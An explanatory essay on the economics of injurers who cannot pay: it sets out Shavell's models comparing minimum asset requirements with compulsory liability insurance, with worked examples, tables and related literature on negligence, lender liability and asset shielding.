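# Minimum Asset Requirements versus Compulsory Liability Insurance for Injurers Who Cannot Pay

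## Why injurers who cannot pay take too much risk

Accident law, the main part of tort law, lets victims of harm sue whoever caused it and collect damages. Damages compensate victims, and the prospect of paying them gives anyone engaged in a dangerous activity a financial reason to be careful. A trucking company that expects to pay for its crashes, for example, will spend money on brakes. That reason weakens when the company could not pay for the harm it might cause. A defendant who owns $100,000 can pay no more than that, so a $1 million accident costs the defendant no more than a $100,000 one.

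An injurer is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages it is liable for. Some lawyers keep the term for people who own nothing, but economists use it in this wider sense, which can include quite rich parties. A nightclub fire may cost more than the club's owner is worth, and an oil spill or a drug with bad side effects can exhaust a large enterprise's assets. The same question arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, if their systems could do more damage than the companies could pay for. Lawmakers commonly respond either by barring parties that own too little from the activity or by requiring everyone who engages in it to buy liability insurance.

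### What a solvent injurer does

Economists usually start from an accident between strangers in which only the injurer can act to prevent the harm. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) illustrates the rule with an accident that causes harm of 100 and becomes less likely as the injurer takes more care. Expected harm is the probability of the accident times the harm.

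| Care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Moderate care is best. High care would cost another 3 and prevent only 2 of expected harm, so society is better off accepting the 10% risk. An injurer who can pay bears both the cost of care and the cost of the harm. If it is also risk-neutral (indifferent between a 10% chance of losing 100 and a certain loss of 10), its expected costs are the numbers in the last column, so it chooses moderate care without any court or regulator having to work out the table.

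The general version needs a few symbols. Let x be care, measured by its cost, p(x) the probability of an accident given that care, and h the harm. Society wants x to minimise

x + p(x)h.

Each extra unit of care lowers p(x), but by less than the one before. The sum of care and expected harm, x + p(x)h, is therefore smallest at the level x* where one more unit of care prevents exactly one unit of expected harm: −p′(x*)h = 1. A solvent injurer under strict liability minimises the same sum and so also chooses x*.

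The injurer also decides whether to engage in the activity at all. If g is its gain from the activity, taking part is socially desirable only when g is at least x* + p(x*)h, which is 13 in the example. Social desirability here depends only on total gains minus the cost of care and expected harm, not on how these are distributed. A solvent injurer bears the full 13 itself, so it stays out if its gain is smaller.

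### What changes when assets fall short

Now give the injurer assets of y, where y is less than h. After an accident it loses y and no more. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes its costs as x + p(x)min(y, h), which for this injurer is

x + p(x)y.

Putting different assets into the example above gives the following choices.

| Assets | Care chosen | Injurer's own expected cost | Cost to society |
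|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Moderate | 13 | 13 |
| 80 | Moderate | 11 | 13 |
| 50 | None | 7.5 | 15 |
| 20 | None | 3 | 15 |

An injurer with assets of 50 takes no care, because moderate care would cost 3 and save only 2.5 (five percentage points off the risk of losing 50). With assets of 80, the injurer still takes the right care but participates too readily, going ahead for any gain above 11 when the activity costs society 13. With assets of 20, it goes ahead for any gain above 3, and the activity, without care, costs society 15.

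Care stays the same when assets fall to 80 only because the example has just three levels of care. When the injurer can adjust care smoothly, care falls as soon as assets drop below the harm. The injurer chooses the level of care at which −p′(x)y = 1, and since y is smaller than h, that level is below x*. The less the injurer owns, the less care it takes. Each reduction in care below x* also raises total social costs, because the forgone care would have prevented more harm than it cost.

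Participation decisions also worsen. An injurer with assets y chooses care x(y) and ignores p(x(y))(h − y) of the expected harm when deciding whether to participate. This amount grows as assets fall, because more of the harm from each accident goes unpaid and the injurer takes less care, which makes accidents more likely.

In Shavell's dollar figures, a person with assets of $100,000 runs a 1% risk of causing harm of $1,000,000. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person's expected liability is only $1,000. Leaving aside the cost of care, anyone in this position who gains between $1,000 and $10,000 from the activity will take part, even though the expected harm exceeds the gain. The person will also take too few precautions. A $500 safety device that cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point reduces expected harm by $1,000 but expected liability by only $100, so the person will not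 buy it.

An injurer still has every reason to prevent accidents small enough for it to pay for, but it neglects precautions that matter only in a catastrophe. Shavell gives the example of an extra concrete shell around a nuclear reactor core, which is useful only if the core ruptures and the losses run far past the owner's net worth. Injurers can also partly choose how many assets they hold. A person can put a house in a relative's name and a firm can move property to a holding company, and either step lowers y without changing h.

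### Summers, Shavell and the negligence rule

Summers (1983), in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, a comment in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, studied risk-neutral injurers without liability insurance and showed that a lack of assets does less damage under negligence than under strict liability. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, reached the same result, working from a draft that predated Summers's comment. He also added liability insurance, allowed for risk-averse injurers, and separated the decision to take part in an activity from the choice of care.

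Under the negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the standard set by the court, known as due care. Suppose the court sets due care at the moderate level in the example. An injurer that meets the standard spends 3 and owes nothing if harm occurs. One that takes no care has a 15% chance of losing all its assets, so due care is cheaper for anyone with assets above 20. Under strict liability the threshold is 60, because moderate care only lowers the chance of paying from 15% to 10%. An injurer with assets of 40, which could pay less than half of the harm, would therefore take moderate care under negligence but no care under strict liability. Shavell proved that in the general model, too, injurers begin to take due care at some level of assets below the harm. Only those with very little still find it cheaper to be negligent.

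A negligence rule does not correct the decision whether to engage in the activity, though. A party that takes due care pays no damages, so in the example it compares its gain with a cost of 3, although the activity costs society 13. This is true of rich and poor injurers alike.

Negligence's advantage over strict liability in inducing care is also less secure than it looked in the 1980s. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, object that the early models leave out the courts' rule that a negligent injurer owes nothing if the accident would have happened even with due care. In the example, a careless injurer has a 15% chance of an accident and a careful one has 10%, so two-thirds of the careless injurer's accidents would have happened anyway. If courts can tell which ones, a careless injurer has only a 5% chance of having to pay, and the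 threshold for taking due care rises back to 60, the same as under strict liability. In other versions of their model, negligence does better or worse than strict liability, depending largely on whether care makes accidents rarer or smaller.

The result also depends on whether care costs money. Shavell treats care as effort or attention, which leaves the injurer's assets intact. If the injurer has to buy care, the money spent is no longer available to a victim, so an injurer who would lose everything in an accident bears only part of the cost. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) finds that strict liability then produces more care than negligence, which reverses the earlier ranking. *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest 2006) shows that such an injurer may spend more on care than society would want. The effect is small when accidents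 are rare. With a 1% risk, a dollar spent on care has an expected cost to the injurer of 99 cents, because there was a 1% chance of losing the dollar anyway. The basic result, that injurers who cannot pay take too little care, therefore seems to hold for the low-probability, high-harm activities that worry regulators most.

### Why they do not insure

For a premium π, a liability insurer promises coverage of c, the amount it will pay if the insured causes an accident. This coverage could let someone with $10,000 pay for harm of $50,000, but that person does not want to buy it.

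Shavell works through the case in a footnote. The risk of an accident is 10%. Without insurance, the person's expected cost is 10% of $10,000, or $1,000. If the person buys $1,000 of coverage at the fair price of $100 (10% of $1,000), $9,900 is left. An accident would still wipe that out, because $1,000 of coverage is far less than the $50,000 liability. The expected cost is now $100 plus 10% of $9,900, or $1,090.

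The extra $90 goes to the victim. After an accident, the victim would collect the $1,000 of coverage and the buyer's remaining $9,900. That is $900 more than without insurance, and a 10% chance of $900 is worth $90. So even though the insurer charges a fair price, the buyer is paying for liability that bankruptcy would have wiped away.

A risk-neutral person whose assets fall short of the harm will therefore never buy coverage voluntarily. Most people dislike risk and will pay something to avoid it, but they may not be willing to pay the full premium. An injurer with $20,000 who faces a 10% risk of owing $100,000 would have to pay $10,000 for full coverage. That is half of everything he or she owns, and 80% of it would go towards covering the $80,000 that he or she could not have paid anyway. In the 1986 article Shavell shows that when the risk is fixed, there is a critical level of assets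 below which people buy no insurance and above which they buy full coverage. The people who stay uninsured are therefore also the ones with the weakest reasons to be careful. The critical level depends on how much people dislike risk. For someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of wealth, a standard textbook case, and who faces the same 10% risk of owing $100,000, it is about $53,000.

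In the model, injurers demand even less insurance under negligence, because taking due care protects them and costs less than a policy. Some demand returns when courts misjudge who was careful.

### Two remedies and two aims

A minimum asset requirement bars any party with assets below a set amount a from the activity. This excludes some parties whose gain from the activity would exceed the harm they would be expected to cause. A compulsory insurance requirement allows a party to take part if its assets y, minus the premium π, plus the coverage c, total at least a set amount z. However, insurance can weaken the incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe precautions. American states apply one requirement or the other to drivers and to firms that haul hazardous waste, among others.

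Legislators mostly defend such rules as a way of getting victims paid, but victims can be paid without injurers being deterred. If every potential victim carries accident insurance, victims are compensated even when the injurer is penniless, but the injurer has no more reason to be careful than before. If the law instead makes injurers insure in full with insurers who cannot observe care, victims collect everything they are owed, but injurers take no care because they no longer lose anything from an accident.

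Shavell thinks victim compensation is a mistaken justification for compulsory liability insurance, even for car insurance, which is usually justified that way. He argues that victims can buy their own coverage and that lawsuits are an expensive way to get money to them. His 2005 article cites a survey of the American tort system by the consultants Tillinghast-Towers Perrin, in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid.

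The argument assumes that victims insure themselves sensibly. Shavell acknowledged in 1986 that some will not, perhaps because they do not grasp the size of the risk, and answered that the state could require them to buy coverage or set up a public fund. This does not address the common view that the wrongdoer should pay, which Shavell grants matters to people but sets aside for convenience. Legal scholars who start from victims' rights are less willing to set it aside, but they need not give up deterrence. Geistfeld (2025), in *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*, argues that deterrence plays a vital part in a rights-based tort system once one takes seriously how little money there is to compensate victims. Shavell compares the two requirements only on incentives, counting gains, the cost of care and expected harm, but not whether the victim receives the money.

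## The theory of minimum asset requirements

James Boyd noted in 1996 that American companies had to show they had enough capital before they could run landfills, underground fuel tanks, offshore rigs or oil tankers. Economists had written little about how much capital is enough. Shavell's 2005 article seems to contain the first general model of the question, and Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, knew of no other formal study since then. Much of the theory therefore depends on one model's assumptions.

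### What the state can see

The injurers are risk-neutral and strictly liable, as before, and they differ in their assets y and their gain g from the activity. The state knows how likely an accident is at each level of care x, how large the harm would be, and how assets and gains vary across the population. For any particular person, however, it can observe only assets. It cannot identify the people for whom the activity is worth its risk, because it cannot observe g, or order everyone to be careful, because it cannot observe x. It can only set a minimum asset level a and bar everyone who owns less from the activity.

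People who own the same amount y, where y is less than the harm h, each choose care x(y), as before. Each person's own expected cost is L(y) = x(y) + p(x(y))y, and the expected cost to society is C(y) = x(y) + p(x(y))h.

Everyone in the group whose gain is at least L(y) takes part. The group's contribution to social welfare, per head, is then

V(y) = ∫ [g − C(y)] f(g) dg, over all g ≥ L(y),

where f(g) is the density of gains in the population. People who stay out count as zero. Welfare under a requirement of a is the sum of these contributions over every asset level that the rule admits:

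S(a) = ∫ V(y)w(y) dy, over all y ≥ a,

where w(y) is the density of assets.

The only effect of slightly raising the requirement, a, is to exclude the people who own exactly a, so S′(a) = −V(a)w(a). The state should keep raising it as long as the people it would exclude next do more harm than good.

Some participants in that group have gains between L(a) and C(a). They take part only because they would not have to pay for all the harm, so a higher requirement is beneficial when it keeps them out. Others have gains above C(a), so their participation is worth its risk even at the low level of care they would take, and excluding them is a loss. The state cannot tell the two apart, so it has to weigh the total benefit of excluding the first kind against the total loss from excluding the second.

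The requirement does not make anyone more careful. A person with assets of 60 takes the same care whether the requirement is 0 or 50, because they have the same 60 to lose. Average care among participants rises only because the requirement excludes the least careful people.

### When a requirement helps, and how high it should be

People with no assets have nothing to lose from liability, so they take no care and all engage in the activity, however little they gain. Because Shavell assumes that assets and gains are unrelated, this group's average gain equals that of the whole population, E(g). Each member causes expected harm of p(0)h, so V(0) = E(g) − p(0)h.

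The best asset requirement, a*, is above zero if and only if the average gain is below the expected harm with no care, or E(g) < p(0)h. Under this condition, barring people with no assets raises welfare. Otherwise, people with no assets are worth admitting on average. Groups with more assets take more care, and fewer of their low-gain members take part, so V(y) rises with y. Everyone else is therefore worth admitting too, and no requirement helps.

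When the condition holds, a* is the asset level at which V is zero. Kim and Koh's intuition for the optimum, given for a close variant of the model, is that participants who own exactly a* gain, on average, as much as they cost society.

Suppose, for example, that the harm is 100 and the risk is 10% whatever anyone does, so that expected harm is 10, and that gains are spread evenly between 0 and 12. The average gain of 6 is less than the expected harm, so some requirement is worthwhile. People with assets of 80 expect to pay 8 and take part only if they gain between 8 and 12. Their average gain is 10, so a* is 80. If gains range from 0 to 18 instead, a* falls to 20, because people with assets of 20 take part when they gain between 2 and 18, which again averages 10. If gains range from 0 to 20, a* is zero. The state should therefore require less in assets when people gain more from the activity,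 even if the expected harm is the same.

Shavell proves that requiring assets equal to the harm is always too strict, and the case with gains from 0 to 12 shows why. People who own 99 expect to pay 9.9. Those with gains between 9.9 and 10 take part when they should not, but they make up less than 1% of the group and cost society at most 0.1 each. Those with gains above 10 make up a sixth of the group and contribute 1 each on average. Barring the whole group would therefore cost about 400 times as much as it saved. As assets approach the harm, people's own decisions become nearly right, so barring them corrects almost nothing but still shuts out worthwhile participants. The proof requires that care make accidents rarer. Kim and Koh find that a* can exceed the harm when care makes accidents smaller instead.

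Relaxing some of the other assumptions has little effect on the conclusions. Shavell treats the gain as something a court cannot seize, such as the pleasure of a drive to the cinema. A firm's gain is money, and if the firm still has that money after an accident, it has y + g at stake and takes more care than it would with only y at stake. His conclusions otherwise stand as long as y + g is less than h. He argues that they also hold under negligence, because a party poor enough to ignore due care is liable for the accidents it causes, much as under strict liability.

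The assumption that assets and gains are unrelated seems more important. Poor people may gain more from some activities than rich people. For example, someone who cannot afford to live near work may need a car more than someone who can. A requirement would then exclude more people whose participation is worthwhile than the model implies, so a* should be lower. If gains rise with wealth, a* should be higher.

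### The fixed-risk example

Shavell uses two small examples to compare asset requirements with compulsory insurance, and each also shows a different weakness of asset requirements alone.

In the fixed-risk example, the harm is 100 and the risk is 10% regardless of care. Two-thirds of people gain 5 from the activity and one-third gain 15. Expected harm is 10, so ideally everyone who gains 15 would take part and nobody else would.

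People with assets below 50 have an expected liability below 5, so they all take part. Their average gain is 8.33, and society loses an average of 1.67 per person. Above 50, expected liability deters people who gain 5 but not those who gain 15, so everyone decides correctly. The optimal requirement, a*, is therefore 50. A person with assets of 60 could pay only 60% of the harm, but that is enough to make them decide correctly, so a requirement of 100 would exclude such people with no benefit.

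Even at 50, the requirement bars some people who should be allowed to take part. One-third of those with assets below 50 gain 15 from an activity that costs society 10. Barring everyone below 50 avoids a net loss of 1.67 per head. If the state could observe each person's gain, it would admit only this third, for a net benefit of 1.67 per head across the whole group. The best asset requirement therefore achieves only half of the possible improvement among people below the threshold. The main attraction of compulsory insurance is that some of these people could afford it.

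### The two-wealth example

In the two-wealth example, people have assets of 20 or 50 and gain 5 or 13 from the activity, with all four combinations equally common. The harm is again 100. Taking care costs 2.49 and cuts the risk of harm from 15% to 10%. Care is worth taking because it prevents 5 of expected harm, which lowers the activity's total cost to society from 15 to 12.49. Ideally, everyone who gains 13 would take part and take care.

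Without any requirement, people behave as follows.

| Assets | Gain | Money spent on care | Own expected cost | Takes part? | Contribution to welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 3 | Yes | −10 |
| 20 | 13 | 0 | 3 | Yes | −2 |
| 50 | 5 | 2.49 | 7.49 | No | 0 |
| 50 | 13 | 2.49 | 7.49 | Yes | 0.51 |

People with assets of 20 would save only 1 in expected liability by taking care, which is less than care costs, so they take none. People with assets of 50 save 2.5, slightly more than care costs, so they take care. They would stop if they had slightly less to lose.

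Average welfare is −2.87 with no rule. Any asset requirement above 20 and up to 50 excludes the injurers in the top two rows and raises average welfare to 0.13. The ideal is 0.26, twice as much.

This shortfall has a different cause from the one in the fixed-risk example. People with assets of 20 who gain 13 would take no care, so their participation would cost society 15, more than they gain, and the state is right to bar them. Their participation would be worthwhile only if something made them careful, which an asset requirement cannot do.

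### When owners can put in more capital

The analysis so far assumes that everyone's assets are fixed, so a person who falls short of the requirement has to stay out of the activity. Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose only what they have put into it, but some may be able to put in more to meet the requirement.

*How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford 1995) studies a firm whose owner borrows to finance a project that might injure outsiders. The owner decides how much to spend on safety by comparing what the firm would be worth with and without an accident. The more of the owner's wealth is in the firm, the larger that difference, and the more care the owner takes. In the previous section's example, an injurer with 50 to lose took no care and one with 80 took moderate care. An owner with 50 in the firm and 30 in a protected savings account therefore takes no care,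 but would take moderate care if the law required all 80 to be in the firm.

Unlike Shavell's minimum asset requirement, Pitchford's minimum equity requirement improves care without excluding anyone. The best level for the requirement is the most the owner can invest.

Pitchford was mainly interested in whether lenders should pay for harm that their borrowers cannot pay for. A lender who might have to pay would charge more for the loan, so the borrower would have less to lose in an accident and less reason to prevent one. In his model, a minimum equity requirement is as efficient as making lenders liable for part of the harm, and both are more efficient than making lenders fully liable or not liable at all. Victims can receive more, however, when lenders are partly liable. Ono and Maeda (2003) explain in *Lender Liability for Environmental Risk Revisited* that later economists have disputed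 his finding that lender liability can make accidents more frequent. That dispute is not about the equity requirement.

Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, object that Pitchford takes the owner's wealth as given. They argue that if the law demands no more than each owner has, people with very little wealth may end up owning hazardous industries. They point out that if owners had to prove wealth equal to the cost of an accident, there would be no conflict between paying victims and preventing accidents. That is true of the owners who remain, but the rule would also exclude everyone poorer, which is the drawback that Shavell's model measures.

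In a brief comment, Shavell says he thinks the best requirement is higher when injurers can adjust their assets, because an efficient firm that falls short can look for more investors instead of closing, so the requirement excludes fewer worthwhile participants. The requirement should still usually be less than the harm, because raising capital is costly. If raising capital cost nothing, the state could require assets equal to the harm, and everyone would comply and then behave ideally.

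### When owners take capital out

An injurer's assets can also fall after the state has checked them. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, describe New York taxi owners in the 1990s, when accidents involving taxis and other hired cars rose by 41%. A medallion, the permit to run a cab, was worth about $275,000, but owners often used it as security for loans. Lenders were paid before accident victims, which left little for the victims to collect. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with only two or three medallions each.

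In Che and Spier's illustration, an owner needs a $300 medallion to earn $200, and an accident would cause $1,000 of harm. Care costs the owner $18 and cuts the risk of an accident from 20% to 10%. If the owner borrows $300 against the medallion, the remaining $200 is at stake, and care is worth taking because it reduces the owner's expected loss by $20. But if the owner also borrows against the $200 and spends or hides the cash, the owner has nothing to lose and takes no care. A requirement based only on what the firm owned, without subtracting secured loans, would treat these two situations as the same.

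Che and Spier suggest letting secured lenders be paid before victims only up to a limit, ideally the amount the business needed to start. With a limit of $300, the owner has no reason to borrow more and still takes care. Something similar seems necessary for an asset requirement to work at all, because the assets have to be there, and within victims' reach, when the accident happens.

Holding the required assets is expensive. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, point out that a firm would have to post a bond or keep its required capital in risk-free assets, and that firms together would set aside far more than the harm they are expected to cause. If 100 firms each had a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, they would tie up $100 million against an expected loss of $1 million. Returns would fall, and investors would move their money out of risky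 industries, including some worth having. The state would also have to determine the right amount of capital for each kind of firm. If it set the amount too high, fewer new firms could enter, and existing ones could charge monopoly prices. Shavell's model omits these costs, and including them would lower a*.

### Firms, strangers and customers

In *Minimum Asset Requirements*, an earlier version of the 2005 article, Shavell (2002) looks more closely at firms. He assumes a competitive industry whose firms differ in production costs as well as assets.

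When the victims are strangers, such as people living near a chemical spill, the results are much the same as for individuals. Without a requirement, firms that could not pay for the harm they cause sell too cheaply, and the industry produces too much. A requirement removes the firms with the fewest assets, including some of the most efficient producers. It also raises the price, which draws in firms whose costs had been slightly too high to compete. Some of these firms also cannot pay for all the harm they might cause, so the condition for a requirement to be worthwhile is slightly stricter than it is for individuals. The best requirement is again lower than the harm.

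The conclusion is different when a firm's victims are its own customers. Take a firm with assets of 20 whose product could cause its buyer harm of 100. If the firm takes no care, the risk is 15%, and the buyer's expected loss is 15% of the 80 that the firm could not pay, or 12. If the firm spends 3 on moderate care, the risk falls to 10% and the buyer's expected loss to 8. A buyer who can see the difference will pay 4 more for the safer product. The firm also saves 1 in expected liability, so spending 3 on care brings it 5, the entire reduction in expected harm. The firm therefore takes the right amount of care despite its limited assets, and a minimum asset requirement would only put it out of business.

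Now suppose that buyers can see the firm's assets but not how careful it is. The firm cannot charge more for being careful, so it takes no care. Buyers can work out that a firm with so few assets to lose will be careless, so they deduct the expected loss of 12 from what they are willing to pay. They therefore buy only if the product is still worth its full cost to society. Care is too low, but a minimum asset requirement would not increase it and would only prevent sales that were worth making.

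Buyers may not know a firm's assets, but Shavell argues that firms will reveal them if they can, for example in a statement certified by an accountant. Buyers assume that a firm that keeps quiet has the average assets of all the quiet firms. Firms with more than that average can get a better price by disclosing, so they do, and the average among the rest falls. The next richest firms then have the same reason to disclose, and this continues until practically every firm has.

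A minimum asset requirement could help if firms had no credible way to reveal their assets. In Shavell's example, two firms with ample assets each spend 5 on production and 10 on care, which makes their product safe. Two firms with no assets take no care, and their product has a 50% chance of causing harm of 100. Buyers value the product at 20. The safe firms need a price of at least 15, but the careless firms would sell at that price too. Buyers who could not tell them apart would expect an average loss of 25 from harm, which exceeds the product's value to them, so nobody would buy. With an asset requirement, only the safe firms could sell, at a price between 15 and 20, and everyone involved would benefit. Shavell argues, however, that a state able to enforce the requirement must be able to see firms' assets, so it could publish them instead.

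Shavell therefore wants to limit asset requirements to activities that endanger strangers. States also apply them to home builders, insurers and banks, whose customers often bear the loss when the firm cannot pay.

Shavell's argument relies on customers being well informed. They have to know the probability of a rare accident, or infer how careful a firm will be from how much it owns. That may be reasonable to expect of a company buying industrial equipment, but less so of a family choosing a builder. Shavell notes that economists usually assume bank depositors do not know how likely their bank is to fail. If so, the market does not penalise a riskier bank by making it pay depositors more interest. Unlike the failure of most firms, a bank's failure can also cause others, which harms people who were never its customers.

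## The theory of compulsory insurance when insurers can see precautions

An asset requirement excludes people who could pay for the harm they are expected to cause but not for an actual accident. In 1986 Shavell gave the example of a chemical plant where an accident might cost several million dollars but is so unlikely that expected harm is only about $100,000. Anyone willing to pay $100,000 to operate the plant should be allowed to, but requiring owners to have $2 million would exclude some of them. Compulsory insurance could let them operate, because an insurer charges for expected harm.

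Under the usual rule, a party's assets, minus the premium, plus its coverage must reach the required level:

y − π + c ≥ z.

The left-hand side is what a victim could collect after a large accident. A party that already owns z does not have to buy insurance. Shavell reports that most of the statutes he examined follow essentially this rule. Florida's hazardous waste law, which Kim and Koh quote, accepts cash, trust funds, surety bonds, letters of credit and corporate guarantees as well as insurance.

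In the model, insurers compete and have no running costs, so the premium equals the expected payout, π = p(x)c. Insurers can see how much care a customer takes and charge accordingly, but the state cannot see this, perhaps because it has less expertise. Shavell (2000) points out in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* that even an insurer that learns about care only after an accident can encourage it by refusing to pay customers who fell short of an agreed standard.

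Suppose that z is 100 and the risk of an accident is 10%. A party with assets of 50 needs coverage of 55.56, which costs 5.56 and leaves it with 44.44 to cover the rest. A party with assets of 10 can just comply by spending everything it has on coverage of 100. In general, a party needs assets of at least p(x)z to take part, which in this example is a tenth of what it would need under an asset requirement of 100.

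### Who buys, and why buyers take more care

Parties that own at least z buy no coverage. Those that own less than the harm still have no reason to insure voluntarily, and those that own more are no better or worse off with a fairly priced policy. Parties that own less than z must buy coverage, and they buy the minimum the rule allows.

The reason is clearest from what a buyer expects to pay. It spends x on care and π on the premium, and with probability p(x) it loses the rest of its assets, y − π. Because π = p(x)c, the total is

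x + p(x)c + p(x)(y − π) = x + p(x)(y − π + c).

The last bracket is the amount available to the victim. Every extra dollar in it costs the buyer p(x) dollars and brings a risk-neutral buyer no benefit, as long as the harm is larger than the total. The buyer therefore stops at the legal minimum, where the bracket equals z, and its expected cost is

x + p(x)z.

An uninsured party with assets of z would face the same cost. The buyer therefore takes the same care as that party, x(z), and requires the same minimum gain to take part. The buyer's own assets, y, determine only whether it can afford the premium. Among buyers who can, one with assets of 10 behaves just like one with assets of 90.

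In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 runs a 1% risk of causing $1,000,000 of harm, and a $500 safety device would cut that risk by 0.1 percentage points. Without insurance, the device is not worth buying because it reduces the person's expected losses by only $100. With $500,000 of coverage, the premium is $5,000, and the device reduces it by $500. The person also still has most of the original $100,000 to lose, so the device saves nearly $600 in total and is worth buying.

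The reward is still less than the $1,000 of expected harm that the device prevents. A device costing $700 would also be worth having, but this person would not buy it. The reward would match the social benefit only if z were the full $1,000,000.

The decision to take part in the activity improves in the same way. An uninsured person expects to pay $1,000 in damages, while an insured person expects to pay nearly $6,000 in premium and damages. Insured people who would gain less than that stay out, as they should, because the expected harm is $10,000. Shavell's 2000 article adds that the premium can also affect how much people engage in an activity. If insurers charge by the mile driven or the gallon of oil shipped, the injurer pays for the expected harm from each additional mile or gallon. Insurers can probably check miles and gallons more easily than they can check care.

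### Why insurance beats the best asset requirement

In the two-wealth example, the best asset requirement had to bar people with assets of 20 who gained 13, since they would have taken no care. Compulsory insurance can make these people careful. With z equal to the harm of 100, taking care lowers their premium from 14.12 to 8.89 and costs them only 2.49. People with assets of 50 have the same incentive.

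| Assets | Gain | Own expected cost with care | Takes part? | Premium paid | Contribution to welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 12.49 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 13 | 12.49 | Yes | 8.89 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 5 | 12.49 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 13 | 12.49 | Yes | 5.56 | 0.51 |

Everyone who gains 13 takes part carefully, and nobody else takes part. Average welfare is 0.26, which is the ideal level and twice what the best asset requirement achieves.

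Shavell proves that when insurers can see care, the best insurance requirement, z*, always produces higher welfare than the best asset requirement, a*. The proof chooses an insurance requirement whose premium would cost someone with assets of exactly a* everything they have. This requirement bars the same people as the asset requirement does, and it makes some of the others behave better.

In one example, an activity has a fixed 10% risk of causing harm of 100, and people's gains from it are spread evenly between 0 and 19.5. People with assets of 5 expect to pay 0.5, so they take part if they gain more than that. Those who take part gain 10 on average, which equals the expected harm, so a* is 5. If an insurance requirement of 50 replaces the minimum asset requirement, full coverage costs 5, so people with assets below 5 are again unable to take part. People with assets above 50 buy no insurance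 and behave as before.

People who own between 5 and 50 previously expected to pay a tenth of their assets, and now they all expect to pay 5. Some of them drop out, but those people would have gained less than 5 from an activity that costs society 10. If people could reduce the risk by taking care, those who stayed would take more, because they would act as if they had 50 to lose.

Sometimes a* is higher than the premium for covering the entire harm. When gains run only from 0 to 12, for example, a* is 80, but coverage of 100 costs 10. The state can then require full coverage, which also opens the activity to people with assets between 10 and 80. They pay for all the harm they are expected to cause, so they take part only if they gain at least 10, and admitting them can only help. (If a* is zero, Shavell's argument establishes only that insurance does no worse.)

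Kim and Koh find that insurance is also better in their variant of the model, where care makes accidents smaller instead of rarer, as long as insurance does not weaken the motive to take care. They also show that z* should be higher than a*. A regulator that requires $1 million in assets should therefore raise that figure if it starts accepting insurance as well. The higher requirement is not necessarily stricter, because a party can now meet it by paying a premium.

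### When full coverage is too much to ask

If z equals the harm h, everyone who takes part behaves ideally. The requirement should therefore never exceed h, because raising it further would exclude more people without improving anyone's behaviour. But even z = h can be too high, because people who own less than the premium for full coverage, p(x*)h, cannot take part, however much they would gain.

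In Shavell's example, full coverage against a 1% risk of a $1,000,000 loss costs $10,000. Someone who has $8,000 and would gain the equivalent of $15,000 from the activity ought to take part but cannot afford the policy. The person cannot use the gain to pay the premium if it is not money, like the benefit of having a car, or if the money arrives only after the activity has begun.

If enough people are in this position, requiring full coverage is worse than the best asset requirement and can even be worse than having no rule. Suppose that the risk is again fixed at 10% and the harm is 100, but that gains are spread evenly between 0 and 30. People with no assets now gain 15 on average and cause expected harm of 10, so an asset requirement is not worthwhile at any level. A full insurance requirement would bar everyone with assets below 10, which would lose at least 5 for each person barred.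 It would also keep out richer people when they gain less than 10, but the benefit of that is at most 1.35 per richer person. If a quarter of the population had assets below 10, the requirement would do more harm than good. If hardly anyone did, it would be beneficial, because insurance can improve the behaviour of people who are already worth admitting, which an asset requirement cannot do.

Lowering z often makes unaffordable premiums affordable. In the two-wealth example, a requirement of 50 works just as well as 100. With 50 at stake, people still find care barely worthwhile, and their expected cost of 7.49 deters those who gain 5 but not those who gain 13. The lower requirement would do better if the poorer group had assets of 8 instead of 20. A requirement of 100 would take at least 10, which would exclude the whole group and reduce welfare to 0.13, no better than under the asset requirement.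 A requirement of 50 would take only 5 from someone who has nothing more, and welfare would still reach 0.26.

Insurers' running costs, which the model leaves out, are another reason to prefer a lower z. People with assets of 20 who gain 13 are only 0.51 better off from taking part. If insurers added 6% to the fair premium, these people would stop taking part under a requirement of 100 but not under a requirement of 50.

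### What earlier models assumed

Shavell had shown a simpler result in 1986, that if insurers can see care, making everyone buy full coverage leads to efficient care. Under strict liability, it also leads to the right decisions about whether to take part in the activity. In his example, an electricity company that has to insure in full will choose a nuclear plant over a coal plant only when the saving in production costs exceeds the increase in expected accident losses, which its premiums reflect.

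Jost made the same point in slightly different form in *Limited Liability and the Requirement to Purchase Insurance* (1996), and Shavell repeated it in 2000. Full coverage was best in all three works because Jost and Shavell assumed that everyone could afford the premium, as Shavell acknowledged in a note in 1986 and a footnote in 2000. When he dropped that assumption in 2005, the best coverage requirement could be lower than the harm.

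The earlier models included a benefit that the 2005 comparison leaves out because it assumes everyone is risk-neutral. A risk-averse person who has to insure in full no longer risks losing everything in an accident. This makes the case for insurance stronger than the welfare figures above suggest, at least for individuals.

According to Faure (discussed below), Polborn's *Mandatory insurance and the judgment-proof problem* (1998) made a similar argument for compulsory insurance. Polborn also concluded that the state should never forbid liability insurance. Shavell replied that this conclusion depends on all possible accidents being the same size. In that case, anyone who buys coverage voluntarily buys enough to pay the victim in full, because a policy is no use to a party that would go bankrupt with or without it. If accidents vary in size, a party may insure against ordinary ones and still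 be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Shavell agreed with Polborn that a ban makes no sense when insurers can see how much care a party takes and the state can require full coverage.

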